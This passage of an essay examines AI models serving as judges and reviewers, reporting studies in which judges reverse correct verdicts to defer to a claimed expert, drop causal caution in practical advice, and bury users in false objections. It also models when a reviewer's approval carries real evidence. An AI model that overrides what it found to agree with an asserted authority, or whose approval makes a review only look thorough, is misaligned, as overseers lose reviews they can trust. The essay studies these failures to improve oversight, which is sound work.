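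In one case, the judge found all 200 customer records correctly in place in a database, then failed the work in deference to the supposed expert. Brown and colleagues classify 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases like this, in which the judge stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. A panel of three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, did the classifying, so these percentages are less reliable than the counts of reversals. The Claude judges' reversals were somewhat more common when they took more steps to investigate, but this doesn't show that investigating caused the reversals, because harder tasks may need more steps.

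False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success in four of the five sets. That seems to conflict with *Trusting the Tool*, where the reassuring claims were the harmful ones. The results may differ because the false alarms about code named a particular check, which the model could look for and find. Finding one thing can't refute a claim that some unspecified requirement is unmet. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

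An instruction to distrust earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced helpful reversals, in which the expert's claim corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of claim the judge would see, so it might work less well in ordinary use.

### Checklists and matrices

There is only poor evidence that a structured technique prevents this, even though it makes the model consider every item. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao found that a model judged 10 pairs correctly without an analyser's notes and 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the notes as a checklist, the model judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. Brown and colleagues made a judge list the requirements and cite evidence for each one,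 which reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%.

In another of their tests, Sonnet marked each item on a fixed list of error types as present or absent. When an added sentence asserted that an expert had found the errors, the number of extra items Sonnet marked present was as much as 65% of the number it had previously marked absent. When the sentence only asked it to check for the errors, the increase was 22% to 24%.

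None of these tests used ACH, but they suggest some precautions. The reviewer can request each score in a new conversation that doesn't reveal the other scores or the current favourite. Running the matrix several times will show how much the scores vary.

A well-chosen follow-up question may also recover something the first answer omitted. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models scenarios in which two things were correlated but there was too little evidence that one caused the other. The models expressed appropriate caution in at least 91.7% of academic assessments but at most 18.3% of practical recommendations. A short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationship brought caution back in 71.4% to 100% of cases. However, every scenario called for doubt, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly.

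### Conditions for a useful machine reviewer

A reviewer's approval is useful only if the reviewer would have objected to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that 10% of cargo reports are wrong and that a reviewer objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22, and lowers the chance that a report is wrong from 10% to 2.4%.

Now suppose that the reviewer sees the first verdict and simply adopts it half the time. It objects to only 40% of wrong reports and 5% of sound ones, so its approval leaves a 6.6% chance of error. If H and F are its usual rates of objecting to wrong and sound reports, and s is the probability that it adopts the first verdict, the likelihood ratio of an approval is

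[1 − (1 − s)H] / [1 − (1 − s)F]

As s approaches 1, so does the ratio, and the approval becomes worthless. The reviewer should therefore not see the first verdict. A critic has to see the claims it criticizes, but it can first answer the question from the records alone. A reviewer in a fresh conversation can then check the original claims one at a time, without being told who made them or who has already approved them.

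The reviewer also needs separate sources. Suppose 40% of wrong reports come from an outdated shipping register. A reviewer that uses the same register can't catch those errors, however well it reasons. If it catches 80% of the others, it catches only 48% of all errors, and a report it approves still has a 6% chance of being wrong. Giving it the loading port's records would probably help more than asking it to think harder about the register.

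The reviewer should also be a different model from the one that wrote the material, since models often share errors, but the benefit is hard to measure. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model, all in fresh sessions. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the 29 items with complete records), so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. The matching program also compared objections with Korean text, and 20 of the original model's 30 reviews in its first run were in English, which may have lowered that model's score.

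In *ACT as Human* (2025), models looked for mistakes in the labels of about 50,000 images. The best critic from a different model raised 2,692 false alarms, only 4% fewer than the 2,805 from a model criticizing its own labels. A different but weak model may be a worse reviewer than the original. Song found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, caught 20% of errors with the original request, while a fresh session of the original model caught 27% without it. Different models also have their own gaps in knowledge. About 7% of their unmatched objections appeared to claim that a feature or tool in the material didn't exist.

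Finally, the reviewer must name a check that a person or instrument can carry out, and state what result would show that the objection is wrong. An officer can't act on "the sourcing looks thin", but a phone call to the manufacturer can settle whether these rotors fit a milk separator. Without a check, people have to rely on how serious the objection sounds. In Song's data, reviewers from other models called 70% of their matched objections major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so these severity ratings hardly help anyone decide what to check first.

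### Too many objections and too much reassurance

A language model can keep producing fluent objections to a correct finding for as long as somebody keeps asking. Suppose a commander reads 20 false objections, and each has an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of persuading him to drop the finding. The chance that he keeps it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With three objections, the chance is about 86%.

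Real users also get more objections than they seem to deal with. Nguyen and colleagues put an AI reviewer of papers online, and it produced 27,587 comments in 1,360 reviews, or about 20 each. Users marked 4.9% of the comments as resolved, though some probably fixed problems without marking them. They voted for 407 comments and against 283. An AI system classed 38.5% of those voted against as false positives and another 17.3% as trivial. Users chose which comments to vote on, so these last two percentages don't apply to all 27,587.

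As with a human red team, an organization can limit the number of objections and allow the reviewer to report none. More importantly, an objection should prompt a check, and the result of that check, not the objection alone, should decide whether the finding stands. If time runs out before the check is done, the person in charge has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of acting on an error. The number of objections doesn't show how large either harm would be.

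The opposite danger is that a long list of comments makes a review look thorough. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments on a set of papers but 80% of those about broad matters such as novelty. An AI reviewer of the cargo report might correct a dozen dates without checking whether the intercepted call was about this ship.

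A machine's approval can also mislead the next reviewer. A second model that receives the first model's report that the sources are sound is in the same position as the models that accepted false assurances about code. A person who reads "AI review completed" may stop checking for a similar reason. The record should instead list each check, who or what carried it out, the result, and the reviewer's catch rate on planted errors. If it contains the model's comments but no completed checks, the organization should treat the conclusion as unreviewed.
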